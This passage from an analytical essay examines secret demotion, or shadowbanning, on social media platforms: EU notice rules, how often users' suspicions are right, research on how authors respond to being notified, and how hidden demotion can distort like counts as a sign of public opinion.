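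Better evidence would have to come from inside the platforms, where an inspector could sample posts with reduced scores and check whether the matching notices were sent. Article 40 of the DSA gives approved researchers a right to data from the largest platforms, but Trujillo and colleagues reported in the earlier study that researchers had met widespread obstacles in using that right.

Appeals give a rough idea of what users lose when platforms don't tell them about a decision. The European Commission says that users have appealed 165 million decisions through platforms' own complaint systems since the DSA began to apply, and that platforms reversed 30% of them, or about 50 million. People mostly appeal when they think the platform is wrong, so the error rate for all decisions must be much lower.

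### What authors see in the apps

Authors are more likely to look in the app than in an EU database. Large platforms have added more information to their apps over the years, but most of it concerns whether the software may recommend a post to people who don't follow the author.

In December 2022 Instagram extended its Account Status page so that people with professional accounts, which are for businesses and creators, could check whether Instagram might recommend their posts to non-followers. They could see which posts were causing a problem and then edit or delete them or ask for a review. In May 2023 Instagram said it was testing notifications to tell creators when a watermark might limit a video's reach.

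These measures covered recommendations, which are only part of a post's reach. In January 2022 Instagram had announced that it would also place posts lower in followers' feeds if its software flagged them as possible bullying or hate speech. An author whose post was demoted this way could still have had a clean record on the Account Status page, as Instagram described it that December.

In 2019 Facebook gave people who run pages a "Page Quality" tab, which listed posts it had removed and posts whose reach it was reducing because fact-checkers had rated them false. At first the tab left out clickbait and spam, which Facebook also demoted.

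TikTok's equivalent of demotion is to make a video ineligible for the "For You" feed, where most people watch. In February 2023 it announced a test, in some countries, of a feature that would tell creators which of their videos were ineligible and why, and let them appeal. In 2024 it added an "Account Check" that let creators review their last 30 posts at once. This information matters more to creators on TikTok than it would on a platform where people mainly see accounts they follow.

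In April 2023, X, then called Twitter, said it would put a public "visibility limited" label on posts that might break its rule against hateful conduct. Authors could object to a label, although the company did not promise a reply. It also said it would restrict individual posts, not whole accounts. Six months later, it kept Mekić's whole account out of search without telling him. The tool X began testing in August 2026 would help someone in his position if X opened it to everyone.

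YouTube Studio, the site where uploaders manage their videos, shows them copyright claims, age restrictions and whether a video can earn advertising money. But when YouTube announced in January 2019 that it would recommend borderline videos less, it did not say that it would tell their uploaders.

Most of these tools require authors to check for themselves. Someone who has no reason to suspect a penalty may never open a status page, so these pages do not replace the notice that Article 17 requires. They are still useful, especially to an author who missed a message or wants to know whether a penalty has ended. Vandendriessche spent part of his lawsuit trying to establish whether his had ended.

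Even when a platform notifies an author, the notice may not explain enough for them to understand the decision or judge whether to challenge it. In April 2025 the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (GFF), a German civil rights organisation, filed a complaint about Facebook's moderation decisions under Articles 17 and 24 of the DSA. It filed parallel complaints about Instagram and TikTok. According to GFF's *Beschwerde Moderationsentscheidungen gegen Facebook Art. 17 und 24 DSA* (2025), a statement of reasons must clearly identify the restricted content and include enough of the facts for the user to do both.

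Suppose Facebook tells a user with 300 posts that it has reduced the reach of "some of your content" because it "goes against our standards". On GFF's reading, this is inadequate because the user can't tell which post Facebook means or what was wrong with it. Facebook could reply that Article 17 asks only for as much precision as is reasonably possible, and that it makes hundreds of millions of decisions a year. That is a fair defence of a short explanation, but not of failing to name the post, because the software must have identified the post in order to restrict it.

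## How authors react to silence and to notice

Authors who get no notice can see their view counts fall, and many conclude that the platform is hiding their posts. Researchers have mostly asked people what they believe about this. A few have checked whether the beliefs are true, and even fewer have measured what people do when a platform tells them about a penalty.

### Who suspects a hidden penalty

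CDT surveyed 1,205 American social media users for a report it published in 2022. About 9.2% believed a platform had shadowbanned them in the past year, according to MediaPost's *Almost 10% Of Social Media Users Suspect They Were Shadowbanned*. The share was 8.1% on Facebook, 4.1% on Twitter, 3.8% on Instagram and 3.2% on TikTok.

CDT's *Social Media Shadowbanning Survey* (2022) was open to people under 70 who used social media at least a few times a week. It grouped those who said they knew of a shadowban with those who only suspected one. It described shadowbanned posts as "blocked from public view or from other users' feeds", which fits hiding or delisting better than demotion. People who thought their posts had only been ranked lower might have answered no, so the survey may underestimate how many people suspect demotion.

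Rekdal (2022) reports in *What Is a Shadowban and Why Does It Matter?* that 274 of 1,205 respondents believed they had been shadowbanned. That share, 23%, is well above 9.2%, apparently because CDT set a quota to get enough such people to question in detail. Thakur, CDT's research director, reports in *New CDT research on "Shadowbanning"* that they were disproportionately male, Republican, Hispanic or non-cisgender. The explanations they gave most often were their political views (39%) and their positions on social issues (29%). With only 274 people, the 39% could be wrong by about six points either way. Many felt that the companies were persecuting them.

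Yet 81% of users in the survey accepted shadowbanning in some circumstances. That figure seems to come from a question asking people to tick the kinds of content for which they found it acceptable. Someone who ticked only explicit content would have counted towards the 81%, so the figure is weak evidence that people approve of secret demotion in general.

Suspicion of shadowbanning seems to be more common among minorities. University of Michigan researchers surveyed and interviewed users of different races, genders and sexual orientations. In a survey by one of these researchers, Daniel Delmonaco, and colleagues, about 22% said platforms had shadowbanned them, though the sample deliberately included a large share of minority users. Many felt frustrated and thought worse of the platforms, according to the university's *Shadowbanning* (2024). Some tested one another's suspicions and shared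 the results, a practice the researchers call "collaborative algorithm investigation".

For people who earn money from their posts, investigating whether a platform has demoted them is unpaid labour. In *Dialing it Back*, Kojah, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked eight creators, including pole dancers, plus-size women and LGBTQIA+ people, to keep diaries and then interviewed them. The creators described worrying about their reach, putting effort into the wrong things, and helping other creators work out what the platform was doing. These efforts did not make their income secure. The study cannot show how common such experiences are, because it included only eight people and the researchers chose them for having these problems. But it does show that a hidden penalty can bring authors worry and extra work as well as fewer views.

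Authors can waste this effort because a fall in views has several possible explanations. One TikTok user told *Time* that their videos had been getting thousands, if not hundreds of thousands, of views. After they posted from Black Lives Matter protests and then returned to their usual content, their videos barely got 1,000. TikTok may have penalised the account, or the protest videos may have attracted viewers who did not care for the usual content. The user found it hard to see the drop as anything but a shadowban.

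*Making Sense of Audience Change* (Zhou and Zhou, 2026), a study of the Chinese social media app Xiaohongshu, suggests that how people explain a change in their audience is linked to how they respond. In June 2026 the app launched a World Cup channel, and users thought it was bringing in many more men. The study analysed 262 comments from eight busy discussions. Some commenters blamed the recommendation software, some the company's wish to grow before selling shares, and others the newcomers themselves. Among the 70 comments that gave both an explanation and a response, people who blamed the software mostly relied on technical controls, such as the "not interested" button, which one user claimed to have pressed at least fifty times. People who blamed other users more often blocked or reported them, or tried to teach them how to behave.

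These users were complaining about who had joined the app, not about losing their audience, and the comments cannot show that the explanations caused the responses. But an author whose views have fallen has a similar choice. Someone who suspects a classifier may avoid certain words, while someone who suspects a bored audience may try to make better videos. Without notice, either may be trying to fix the wrong problem.

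### How often the suspicions are right

*Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (Ibrahim and Girmay, 2026) reports that, in CDT's survey, 44% of people who believed they had been shadowbanned inferred it from a fall in engagement, and 42% looked for their posts from a second account. A second account can reveal that a platform has hidden or delisted a post, but a fall in engagement is much weaker evidence.

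The largest test of such suspicions comes from Reddit, which can shadowban accounts in the original sense, by hiding everything they post across the site. A forum's moderators can still make a shadowbanned user's post visible there by approving it. One little-known forum, r/ShadowBan, approves such posts automatically, and a bot replies to tell the author whether Reddit has shadowbanned the account and which of its recent posts have been removed.

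*The Design and Operation of Digital Platform under Sociotechnical Folk Theories* (Suchow, Burton and Ashrafimoghari, 2023) treated each post on the forum as a suspicion of a shadowban and checked whether the account was shadowbanned. In the decade after the forum opened in 2011, 52,539 users posted 94,173 suspicions, of which only 3,247 (3.4%) were correct.

"False" here means that Reddit had not hidden the whole account. Reddit also removes individual posts without telling their authors, and someone who visited the forum after losing a post this way would count as having a false suspicion. In the researchers' survey of 500 users who had posted there in 2021, 10.6% said they had become suspicious because a post had been removed, and 6.2% because a comment had. The most common reason, given by 16%, was getting less engagement than expected. So the share of users who had no penalty of any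 kind must be lower than 96.6%, though the study cannot show how much lower.

The forum is also an imperfect record of who suspects a shadowban, because people can post there out of curiosity and many who suspect one never find the forum. The bot doesn't detect demotion, so the study cannot show how often people are right when they suspect their posts have been demoted.

Research on Twitter also found hidden restrictions to be fairly rare. For *Silenced on social media* (2023), Jaidka, Mukerjee and Lelkes repeatedly tested about 25,000 American accounts in 2020 and 2021. Accounts that behaved like bots were more likely to be shadowbanned, and verified ones less likely. The researchers ran the usernames through Shadowban.eu, which can detect delisting but not a lowered ranking score, as Jaidka, Churina and colleagues explain in *Are shadowbans effective in checking the spread of misinformation?*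 The 2023 study therefore also did not measure demotion.

Even researchers with a lot of data can mistake ordinary differences in views for suppression. In April 2026 Ibrahim and Girmay recorded hourly view counts for 2,753 TikTok videos from 67 political accounts to test whether TikTok gave one side less reach on US immigration enforcement, Donald Trump, or Israel and Palestine. When they pooled all the hourly counts, as some earlier audits had done, they found gaps on Trump and on Israel and Palestine that would almost never arise by chance alone.

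But the typical video appeared in the data 99 times, and its view count hardly changed from one hour to the next. Treating these counts as separate evidence is like asking one person the same question 99 times and reporting 99 respondents. When Ibrahim and Girmay compared accounts instead, the gaps disappeared. They then shuffled the political labels at random, which removed any real difference between the sides. Treating each count as separate evidence still produced a significant gap 95% of the time, while comparing accounts produced one about 4% of the time.

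The two sides also differed in ways unrelated to their opinions. The typical pro-Palestinian account had 3.6 times as many followers as the typical pro-Israeli one, and large accounts tend to get fewer views per follower. The study could not rule out smaller gaps in reach, and it did not test whether TikTok had demoted particular posts. Still, if a comparison based on 556,946 observations can produce a false alarm, so can an author's comparison of this week's views with last week's, and easily.

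### Gaslighting

Leerssen notes that some people dismiss accusations of shadowbanning as paranoia. Kelley Cotter, who studied Instagram's statements on the subject, puts more of the blame on the platforms. She calls their denials "black box gaslighting", meaning that they make people doubt their own perceptions of a ranking system that only the platform can inspect.

In her argument, users notice that their reach has fallen and compare experiences with others, but the platform denies suppressing them. Because they cannot see the ranking system, they cannot disprove the denial, and other people have little reason to believe them over the company. The users may then conclude that nobody saw their posts because the posts were dull. A platform can therefore use its secrecy both to hide the penalty and to discredit those who complain about it.

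Instagram gave users some reason to feel misled. According to Kojah and colleagues, it apologised to pole dancers and admitted mildly suppressing their hashtags and posts. Its chief executive later said that "shadowbanning is not a thing", and the company afterwards admitted that it limited the visibility of some posts. Twitter told its users, "Simply put, we don't shadow ban! Ever." *Shadowbanning Is Big Tech's Big Problem* describes a patent Meta holds, granted in 2015, on showing a blocked comment to its author so that the author does not realise it is blocked. Meta's spokesperson replied that its patents do not necessarily cover the technology in its products. That is fair, since companies patent many things they never use, but a user who knew of the patent would be less inclined to believe a flat denial.

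Platforms usually blame ordinary causes, such as ranking changes and technical faults, when users complain. The Reddit study and the TikTok audit suggest that they are often right. People who stop trusting their own interpretation of their view counts may well be correcting a mistake, whereas gaslighting normally means making people doubt something they had right. The word also implies an intention to deceive, which public statements alone cannot show, and a spokesperson may not know what the software did to a particular account.

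However, Cotter's complaint does not depend on most suspicions being correct. A platform can check whether it penalised a post, but the author cannot. Suppose 100 people complain and the platform has penalised four of them. If it denies shadowbanning in general, it misleads the four and gives the other 96 no new reason to believe it. It could instead tell each of them what its records show. Its failure to do so is the strongest part of Cotter's case, whether or not it means to deceive anyone.

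The moderators who first used shadowbans regretted them for a different reason. Duane Roelands ran a message board at Rutgers University in the late 1980s and early 1990s and secretly banned troublesome users. He told Rekdal that the users never had a chance to learn what they had done wrong. He also said the practice "made our community meaner," because other members could usually tell when someone had vanished, and some began trying to humiliate the banned person in public.

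### What people do when platforms tell them

Sarah Myers West surveyed users whose posts platforms had moderated before the 2016 US election. Some simply wanted an explanation so that they could avoid the problem in future. The best evidence on whether notified users behave differently comes from Facebook. *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) studied 412 million comments by 1.3 million American adults between June and August 2022. Justin Cheng worked for Facebook's owner, Meta.

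Facebook's classifier scored each comment for violence and incitement. Above one threshold, the software hid the comment from other people unless they changed a setting to show all comments. Above a higher threshold, it deleted the comment and warned the author. Authors who had already broken the rules once recently also could not post for a day.

The researchers compared people whose Facebook comments fell just above or just below a threshold, following them for up to 28 days. Comments on either side are much alike, so any difference in how their authors behaved afterwards was most likely caused by what Facebook did to the comment. At the lower threshold, Facebook hid comments on one side without telling their authors and left those on the other side alone. Hiding had no significant effect on how much people posted or how often they broke the rules. At the higher threshold, people whose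 comments Facebook deleted, with a warning, went on to break the rules less than those whose comments it had only hidden. They also commented less at first, then gradually returned to nearly their previous rate, but they continued to break the rules less.

This is encouraging for supporters of notice, since people do not seem to leave a platform that warns them. But Facebook both deleted the comments and sent warnings, so the study cannot separate the two effects. In threads of 20 comments or fewer, deletion also reduced rule-breaking by other participants, who received no warning, so part of its effect there must have come from removing the comment from the conversation. The warning more plausibly explains what the commenters did elsewhere on Facebook over the following weeks.

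The study also measured rule-breaking by counting how many later comments Facebook hid or deleted. The count would fall if people stopped making threats, but also if they learned to phrase threats in ways the software missed.

The finding about hidden comments seems at odds with the interviews, in which creators described hidden penalties as exhausting. The results probably differ because the people did. Someone who leaves an angry comment under a stranger's post may not notice or care that nobody replied, while a dancer who sells classes through Instagram checks her views every day. An average across a million commenters can hide a serious effect on a few people whose income depends on their reach.

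Explanations may strengthen the effect of a warning. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues cite earlier work on Reddit which found that people broke the rules less often after moderators explained why their posts were removed. Shagun Jhaver, Amy Bruckman and Eric Gilbert published research on this question in 2019, but like the Facebook study, it concerns removal rather than demotion. People who lose a post have a strong reason to read the explanation, whereas people whose post is still online may ignore a message saying that fewer people will see it.

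Platforms can also step in before anyone has broken a rule. In a large randomised trial on Twitter led by Matthew Katsaros, the company asked people about to send an offensive reply whether they wanted to reconsider. People who saw the prompt sent fewer offensive replies than those who didn't, and later wrote fewer offensive tweets. The prompt involved no penalty, so the trial suggests information alone can change behaviour. But a person who has not yet posted has less to defend than one whose post the platform has already demoted.

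People have more reason to complain when money is at stake. Creators protested when YouTube began to show them which of their videos had lost advertising, but many were already losing income, so the disclosure cannot explain all of the protest. Creators needed to know which videos were affected before they could show that YouTube had treated similar videos differently. The disclosure either exposed a real fault or, if the creators were wrong, at least gave YouTube a specific accusation to answer. A platform that told millions of ordinary users about demotions would probably face fewer protests per message, since most ordinary users earn nothing from their posts.

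People also appeal formally when they can, as the 165 million appeals in the EU show, though most of those probably concerned removal. Instagram does not seem to have published figures on how often professional users edit, delete or seek a review of posts that it will not recommend. Those figures would show whether authors treat the notices as advice or as accusations.

### Whether anyone has tested notice of demotion

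*Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) reports the two randomised trials that come closest to testing demotion itself. Each studied 100,000 users of Nextdoor, an American social network for neighbours. In the first, in 2022, Nextdoor hid offensive comments by default after someone reported them. This cut views of such comments by only 12%, because many people saw them before anyone complained. In the second, which began in November 2023, software scored posts as soon as they appeared and kept offensive ones out of the feed, which cut views of them by 95%.

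Neither filter had a significant effect on how often people visited, how much they read or how much they wrote, including offensive posts. Grüning and Katsaros attribute this partly to authors not knowing that Nextdoor had acted. They think hiding comments had no effect on Facebook for the same reason, and expect that telling authors would reduce the number of offensive posts.

The trials cannot confirm this because Nextdoor randomized which viewers saw filtered feeds, not which authors had their posts hidden. Whichever group an author was in, their offensive posts were hidden from viewers who had the filter and visible to the others. The trials therefore show how people respond to seeing fewer offensive posts, but provide little evidence of how authors respond to losing their audience. Grüning and Katsaros write that versions with notice have yet to be tested directly.

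No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned authors to be told or not told that a platform had demoted their posts. A platform could take posts that its classifier had already marked for demotion, notify a random half of their authors, and count how many in each half deleted the post, appealed, broke the rules again or left. It could not lawfully do this in the EU, where Article 17 entitles both halves to a notice. It could run the experiment elsewhere, or test different wordings in the EU, such as a notice with only the legally required information against one that explained the rule in plain language.

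### Whether notice would end suspicion

Article 17 does not directly help people who wrongly suspect a demotion, because the platform has no decision to explain to them. If suspicions about demotion were mistaken as often as those on r/ShadowBan, about 97 in every 100 suspicious people would receive no notice. The notice requirement would help them only if they took the platform's silence as proof that it had not penalised them.

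Suchow and colleagues model suspicion as an inference that people make from what they see and what they already believe about the platform. Two authors who see the same low view count can therefore reach different conclusions. In an invented example, both know that ordinary posts do badly about one time in five, and both assume that demoted posts always do. An author who thinks the platform demotes two posts in 100 would expect about 22 of the 100 to do badly, including the two demoted ones, and so would put the chance that their own post was demoted at about 9%. An author who thinks the platform demotes 30 in 100 would expect 44 to do badly and would put the chance at 68%.

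If the platform starts sending notices and the second author gets none, the chance that the post was demoted depends on how often the author thinks the platform sends them. If the author believes that it notifies 27 of the 30 people it demotes, only three demoted posts would have no notice, compared with 14 ordinary failures, and the chance falls from 68% to 18%. If the author believes that it notifies only 10 of the 30, the chance is still 59%. A notice system therefore reassures people only as far as they trust the platform to notify everyone it demotes, and the more persecuted people feel, the less they are likely to trust it.

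Platforms can also tell people that they have no penalty, as Reddit's bot does and as status pages such as Instagram's do for recommendations. On r/ShadowBan the average user posted nearly twice, so one reassuring answer is not always enough. Some users may have come back because something new had happened to their posts.

Instagram's experience suggests that disclosure changes what people complain about. Kojah and colleagues report that after Instagram began showing professional users whether it would recommend their posts, some researchers accepted that it had become more open but argued that it had only renamed shadowbanning "non-recommendable". The same kinds of post, particularly those showing nudity or LGBTQIA+ life, still lost reach disproportionately. These critics no longer had to prove that Instagram was limiting posts, and could argue instead about whether it should.

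## How hidden demotion distorts signs of public opinion

Hidden demotion affects readers as well as authors. Readers can usually see how many people liked a post but often can't see how many people the platform showed it to, so a demoted post can look unpopular just because few people saw it. If readers treat like counts as evidence of public opinion, hidden demotion misleads them. That would strengthen Brown's argument that the public needs to know how platforms moderate.

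### Social proof

Social proof means treating what others appear to like or believe as evidence of what is true, good or normal. *The Ranking Effect* (2025), an experiment on how people browse Reddit, takes the idea from the psychologist Robert Cialdini and measures it by a post's upvotes and comments. Relying on social proof is often sensible. *Irrational herding persists in human-bot interactions* gives the example of a traveller in an unfamiliar city who uses what other customers know by picking the busiest restaurant. But people also fake signs of popularity, for instance by paying others to applaud at the theatre or placing sham bids at auctions.

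*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), by Salganik, Dodds and Watts, reports the best-known experiment on social proof online. The researchers offered 48 songs by unknown bands to 14,341 people, most of them recruited through a website for teenagers. Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The rest also saw how many earlier participants had downloaded each song. The researchers randomly divided this second group into eight "worlds", each with its own download counts starting at zero, so differences between the worlds could come only from chance and people's influence on one another.

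In all eight worlds, popular songs took a bigger share of downloads, and unpopular songs a smaller share, than they did among people who saw no download counts. The same song could do well in one world and badly in another. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. Both effects grew when the researchers ranked the songs by downloads instead of arranging them at random. A social media feed is closer to the ranked list.

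In *Social influence bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor tested the effect of a single vote. According to MIT News, they manipulated the ratings of 101,281 comments over five months on a news site similar to Reddit. A fake up-vote made readers 32% more likely to rate a comment positively and raised its final score by 25%. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, explains that fake down-votes had no overall effect because some readers added down-votes while others countered with up-votes.

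A low count did more harm on Reddit than that result would suggest. Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, added a random up-vote or down-vote to each of about 62,000 new posts and left another 31,000 alone. An up-vote raised final scores by 11% on average and a down-vote lowered them by 5%. For comments, a down-vote cut the final score by 37%, while an up-vote gave no reliable gain. The results may differ because the first site ordered comments by time, whereas a vote on Reddit also moves a post up or down the page. Demotion is more like a Reddit down-vote, since it moves the post down the feed and thereby lowers its count.

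*A Unified Choice Model of News Selection* (D'Ignazi, Starnini and colleagues, 2026) measured the effects of position and like counts separately. In September 2026, the researchers asked 204 Americans to pick one of ten news articles on each of four political topics, and randomly and independently assigned the articles' positions and like counts. If neither had mattered, each article would have had a 10% chance of being picked. Articles with the lowest like counts got 7.2% of clicks, and those with the highest got 21%. Articles in the bottom position got 7.8%, and those at the top got 17.8%. The researchers exaggerated the differences between like counts to make them easier to notice, so like counts may have a weaker effect in a real feed.

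All these experiments measured what people downloaded, clicked or rated, not what they thought the public believed. Wang, Chu and Huang come a little closer in *Do Bandwagon Cues Affect Credibility Perceptions?*, which combines 41 studies. They found that like counts and similar figures make content seem only slightly more credible. So there is good evidence that a low count reduces a post's readers and likes, but much less evidence that it leads readers to conclude the public is against the post. People may also be poor judges of their own reactions. Glenski and Weninger cite a survey in which Reddit users said that other people's votes had little influence on theirs.

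### Two posts with the same support

Suppose a town plans to close its high street to cars, and two people post about it, one for the plan and one against. In this invented example, the platform shows the post in favour to 20,000 people. A classifier wrongly marks the opposing post as misinformation, so the platform shows it to only 4,000. If 5% of viewers like each post, the first gets 1,000 likes and the second gets 200.

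A reader who sees both posts, one with 1,000 likes and the other with 200, may conclude that about five people in six support the plan. That would be reasonable if equal numbers had seen each post, but the reader cannot tell that the audiences differed. Likes per view would give the right answer, because 1,000 out of 20,000 and 200 out of 4,000 are both 5%.

Ordinary ranking also gives posts different audiences, so raw like counts are never a fair comparison. Some of those differences should cancel out over many posts, but a classifier's errors may not. If the classifier reacts to a phrase that opponents of the plan tend to use, it will demote many of their posts, and a reader who looks at 50 posts from each side will be more confident in the wrong conclusion than one who looks at two.

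So it matters whether the platform demotes one opinion more than another. If it had cut both audiences to 4,000, each post would have had 200 likes and the reader would have seen an even split.

One objection is that likes were never a good measure of opinion. Some people avoid liking posts that might embarrass them. When researchers asked about X's decision to hide who had liked a post, people said they would be more willing to like posts on risky topics in private, but *Hiding Liker Identity Did Not Increase Engagement With Reputationally Risky Content* (2026) found no such increase on X itself. Very few people vote at all. On Reddit, about 0.25% of daily visitors vote on what they view, according to *Random Voting Effects in Social-Digital Spaces* (2015).

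Comments are no more representative, but they can still change minds. Donati and Song (2026), in *The Influence of the Vocal Few*, showed posts by an American racial justice organisation to about a million Facebook users. The posts were identical but appeared with two supportive comments, two opposing ones, one of each or none. Opposing comments raised reactions, comments and shares by about 43% compared with no comments. In a separate survey experiment, similar comments made people's attitudes less progressive and cut their donations to the organisation by 7.2%. The comments came from real users, most of whom had been hostile, particularly in conservative areas, where people commented more but reacted less.

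This evidence can also support secret demotion. If a hostile minority writes most of the comments, demoting some of them might give readers a more accurate picture of public opinion. Donati and Song favour including comment sections in platform regulation. But a platform that can demote hostile comments could also demote representative ones, and readers could not tell from the page which it had done.

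### Whether false impressions correct themselves

Van de Rijt (2019), in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, argues that false popularity usually fades. Many people follow the crowd, but enough choose what they prefer that the worse option's lead shrinks, and the smaller lead then persuades fewer of the people who come next. He reanalyzed the music experiments, comparing the first half of downloads in each world with the second. In 15 of the 16 worlds across the two experiments, the song ranking moved closer to the one produced by people who saw no download counts.

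He then ran an experiment with longer sequences of choices. Its 5,068 participants chose between pairs of things such as wallpaper patterns, pieces of music and fictional election candidates. In each of seven pairs, he gave the less-liked option a false lead of about 93% of earlier choices. The better-liked option eventually overtook it in all seven.

Demotion differs from this because it stops people from choosing the post at all. Van de Rijt also tested something close to that. About 550 participants saw only options that earlier participants had chosen, so they saw the popular option more often. In two of the seven pairs, the less-liked option now stayed ahead for good. Those two pairs, on election candidates and environmental ideas, were the closest of the seven to political opinion, though seven pairs are too few to make much of that. He concludes that such lasting errors come mainly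 from limits on what people can choose, and less from a wish to follow the crowd.

A demoted post also has little time to recover. Van de Rijt's false leads took more than 100 choices to disappear, and he was paying people to keep choosing. Most posts lose their audience within a day or two, before any correction could happen.

### Evidence that restrictions are uneven

In 2018 Twitter blamed bugs for some of the restrictions users had complained about. In *Setting the Record Straighter on Shadow Banning*, Le Merrer, Morgan and Trédan (2020) reasoned that a random bug would affect accounts evenly. In April 2020 they tested more than 2.5 million profiles for three restrictions: absence from name suggestions, absence from search, and tweets replaced by a notice that they were unavailable. They found restrictions on 2.34% of accounts in a sample of random users and the people they interacted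 with, compared with 0.50% in a similar sample built around members of the French parliament.

The restricted accounts were clustered. Among users who interacted with a restricted account, 9.3% were restricted themselves, nearly four times the overall rate. In the most extreme case, about 319 of the 703 accounts in one user's network were restricted, compared with about 16 if restrictions had been spread evenly.

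Clustering does not prove that Twitter demoted accounts for their opinions. Spammers often interact with one another, a classifier might react to a community's slang, and a bug could affect people who share a language. Le Merrer and colleagues did not analyse what the accounts posted, so they could not tell these explanations apart. Whatever the cause, if 45% of the people in a community are hard to find, readers will see fewer likes on its posts than its size would suggest.

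More recent evidence on political opinion is weaker. Ibrahim and Girmay's 2026 audit of TikTok found no difference in reach between political sides once they compared accounts. However, anti-Trump and pro-Palestinian videos received more likes, shares and saves per view than pro-Trump and pro-Israeli ones, though about as many comments. Ibrahim and Girmay think the audiences were simply keener, but they accept that the higher engagement does not rule out suppression, since a platform could demote the videos that provoke strong reactions.

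The audit could also detect only a large tilt. Suppose someone picks one account at random from each side of the argument over Trump and compares their views per follower. The audit rules out a gap so wide that one side's account would have the higher figure about three times in four. It could easily have missed a gap where one side's account had the higher figure 65% of the time, which would matter to anyone judging opinion from like counts.

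In *Shaping opinions in social networks with shadow banning*, Chen and Zaman (2024) simulated how far a platform could shift its users' opinions by reducing the visibility of posts. They used the structure of real social networks and assumed that people move slightly towards opinions they see if those opinions are already close to their own. Each day for a simulated year, the software chose which connections to weaken. It could hide one person's posts from another entirely, but could reduce visibility across the network by no more than 5% on average. Depending on the network and the aim, this brought opinions between 7% and 60% closer to the platform's goal than leaving them alone. The software could shift the average opinion, bring opinions closer together or push them further apart.

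Most worryingly, a policy designed to push opinion one way could look neutral. Zaman told Sasin, a Thai business school, that a platform could do this by reducing the visibility of accounts on both sides. In an invented example, a platform that wants people to support lower taxes hides 50 left-wing posts from undecided readers and 50 right-wing posts from committed left-wing readers, who would have ignored them anyway. A count of the hidden posts would show 50 on each side, but undecided readers would see fewer arguments for higher taxes and as many against as before.

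This shows that such a policy is possible, but not that any platform has one. The platform would need a good estimate of each user's opinion, and the simulation assumes that seeing posts changes minds. It also leaves out like counts, so it doesn't test the effect of social proof. Real feeds may be less persuasive than the simulation assumes. Ibrahim and Girmay describe experiments around the 2020 US election in which researchers switched consenting Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed. Their attitudes changed very little, even though the posts they saw changed a great deal. But the experiments changed the feeds of a limited number of people, who still lived among others with ordinary feeds, so they could not show what would happen if a platform skewed the discussion for everyone.

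### Which distortion notice can affect

Like counts can misrepresent public opinion when a platform secretly demotes posts or when people inflate the numbers with fake accounts. If one vote can raise a comment's final score by 25%, inflating a score takes little effort, and *Random Voting Effects in Social-Digital Spaces* warns that several artificial votes would probably have a larger effect than one. Platforms can therefore argue that secret demotion protects readers from false signs of popularity.

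Demotion only partly limits the harm done by fake likes. Suppose 1,000 real people see a post and 50 like it, and the operator of a fake network adds 500 likes, for a total of 550. If the platform demotes the post so that only 200 real people see it, 10 of them will like it and the count will still be 510. Fewer people are fooled, but those who see the post are fooled about as badly. To correct the count, the platform would have to exclude the fake likes.

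At the time of Glenski and Weninger's experiment, Reddit deliberately blurred its totals of up-votes and down-votes to defend against spam, though it said the difference between them was accurate. In 2014 it replaced the totals with a points system that was only roughly accurate. This gave both spammers and honest readers less information.

Telling authors about demotions does not reduce fake likes, and it would make the counts worse if it helped the people behind those likes evade detection. It can reduce some of the distortion that a platform itself causes. An author who learns of a mistake can appeal, and a restored post may collect some of the likes it missed. A platform would also find it harder to secretly demote one side's posts if hundreds of authors could compare notices. But the policy that Chen and Zaman describe might well go undetected, because authors would learn from a notice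 that the platform had restricted a post, but not which readers it had kept the post from. In the tax example, 50 authors on each side would receive a notice, so the platform would look fair.

### Informing readers as well as authors

Notifying the author of a demoted post does not directly inform the readers misled by its like count. In the high street example, the opponent of the plan would learn from a private message why the post had only 200 likes, but everyone else would still be comparing 200 likes with 1,000. The author could announce the demotion in another post, but readers would have to take the author's word for it, and the platform might demote that post too.

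Readers can learn that the like count is unreliable from a public label, such as the "visibility limited" notice that Twitter announced in 2023. Only people who see the post can see the label, however. In the example, 16,000 of the 20,000 people who would otherwise have seen the post would see neither the post nor the label. They might notice only that hardly anyone seemed to object to the plan.

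Labels can also hurt authors. The Ghent court thought that Meta's warnings had probably damaged Vandendriessche's reputation, and a label is a kind of social proof, because readers can infer from it that the platform disapproves. Wording such as "We are showing this post to fewer people, so it may have fewer likes" would help because it contains no accusation, though many readers would still suspect something. The platform could instead let authors choose whether to display the label. This would protect people in Mekić's position, but readers could no longer assume that an unlabelled post had its normal reach.

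Platforms could also show reach beside likes. TikTok already publishes view counts, which allowed Ibrahim and Girmay to calculate likes per view. Unlike a label, this corrects for ordinary differences in ranking as well as for penalties, and the platform does not have to tell the two apart. A view count can itself discourage readers, though, since 4,000 views look worse than 20,000. Showing the percentage of viewers who liked the post would be better.

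Even the percentage of viewers who like a post can mislead if demotion changes who sees it. X kept Mekić's posts from people who did not follow him, and followers are usually friendlier than strangers. Suppose a post would normally reach 2,000 followers, 14% of whom like it, and 18,000 strangers, 4% of whom do. It would get 1,000 likes from 20,000 views, or 5%. If the platform hides the post from all but 2,000 of the strangers, it gets 360 likes from 4,000 views, or 9%, and looks nearly twice as popular as it is. Separate percentages for followers and strangers would solve this.

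Fake accounts are a harder problem. If they added 500 likes, the earlier post would have 550 likes from about 1,500 views, and the 37% like rate would look suspicious to anyone used to 5%. But if their operator also generated 10,000 fake views, the rate would fall back to 5%.

The simplest remedy is to hide the counts from everyone, as D'Ignazi and colleagues did for a separate group of 166 people. Readers then can't be misled by counts that a platform or a spammer has distorted. They would also lose useful information, since van de Rijt thinks later participants in the music study used the download counts to find the better songs. And a post near the top of the feed would still attract more clicks than one near the bottom.

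None of these measures helps people who never saw the post, even though demotion affects their impression of public opinion most. To help them, someone outside the platform would have to check which posts it is withholding and from whom. Chen and Zaman's simulations show that counting the restricted posts on each side of a debate would not be enough. Researchers would also need to know which groups of readers had stopped seeing those posts.

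## Whether notice helps bad actors evade

Platforms mainly defend secret demotion by arguing that notice would help people who break the rules on purpose. This argument holds only if those people don't already know about the demotion, the notice tells them something useful, they then change their accounts or posts in a way that gets past the platform's software, and the extra harm they do outweighs the benefit of notice to everyone else.

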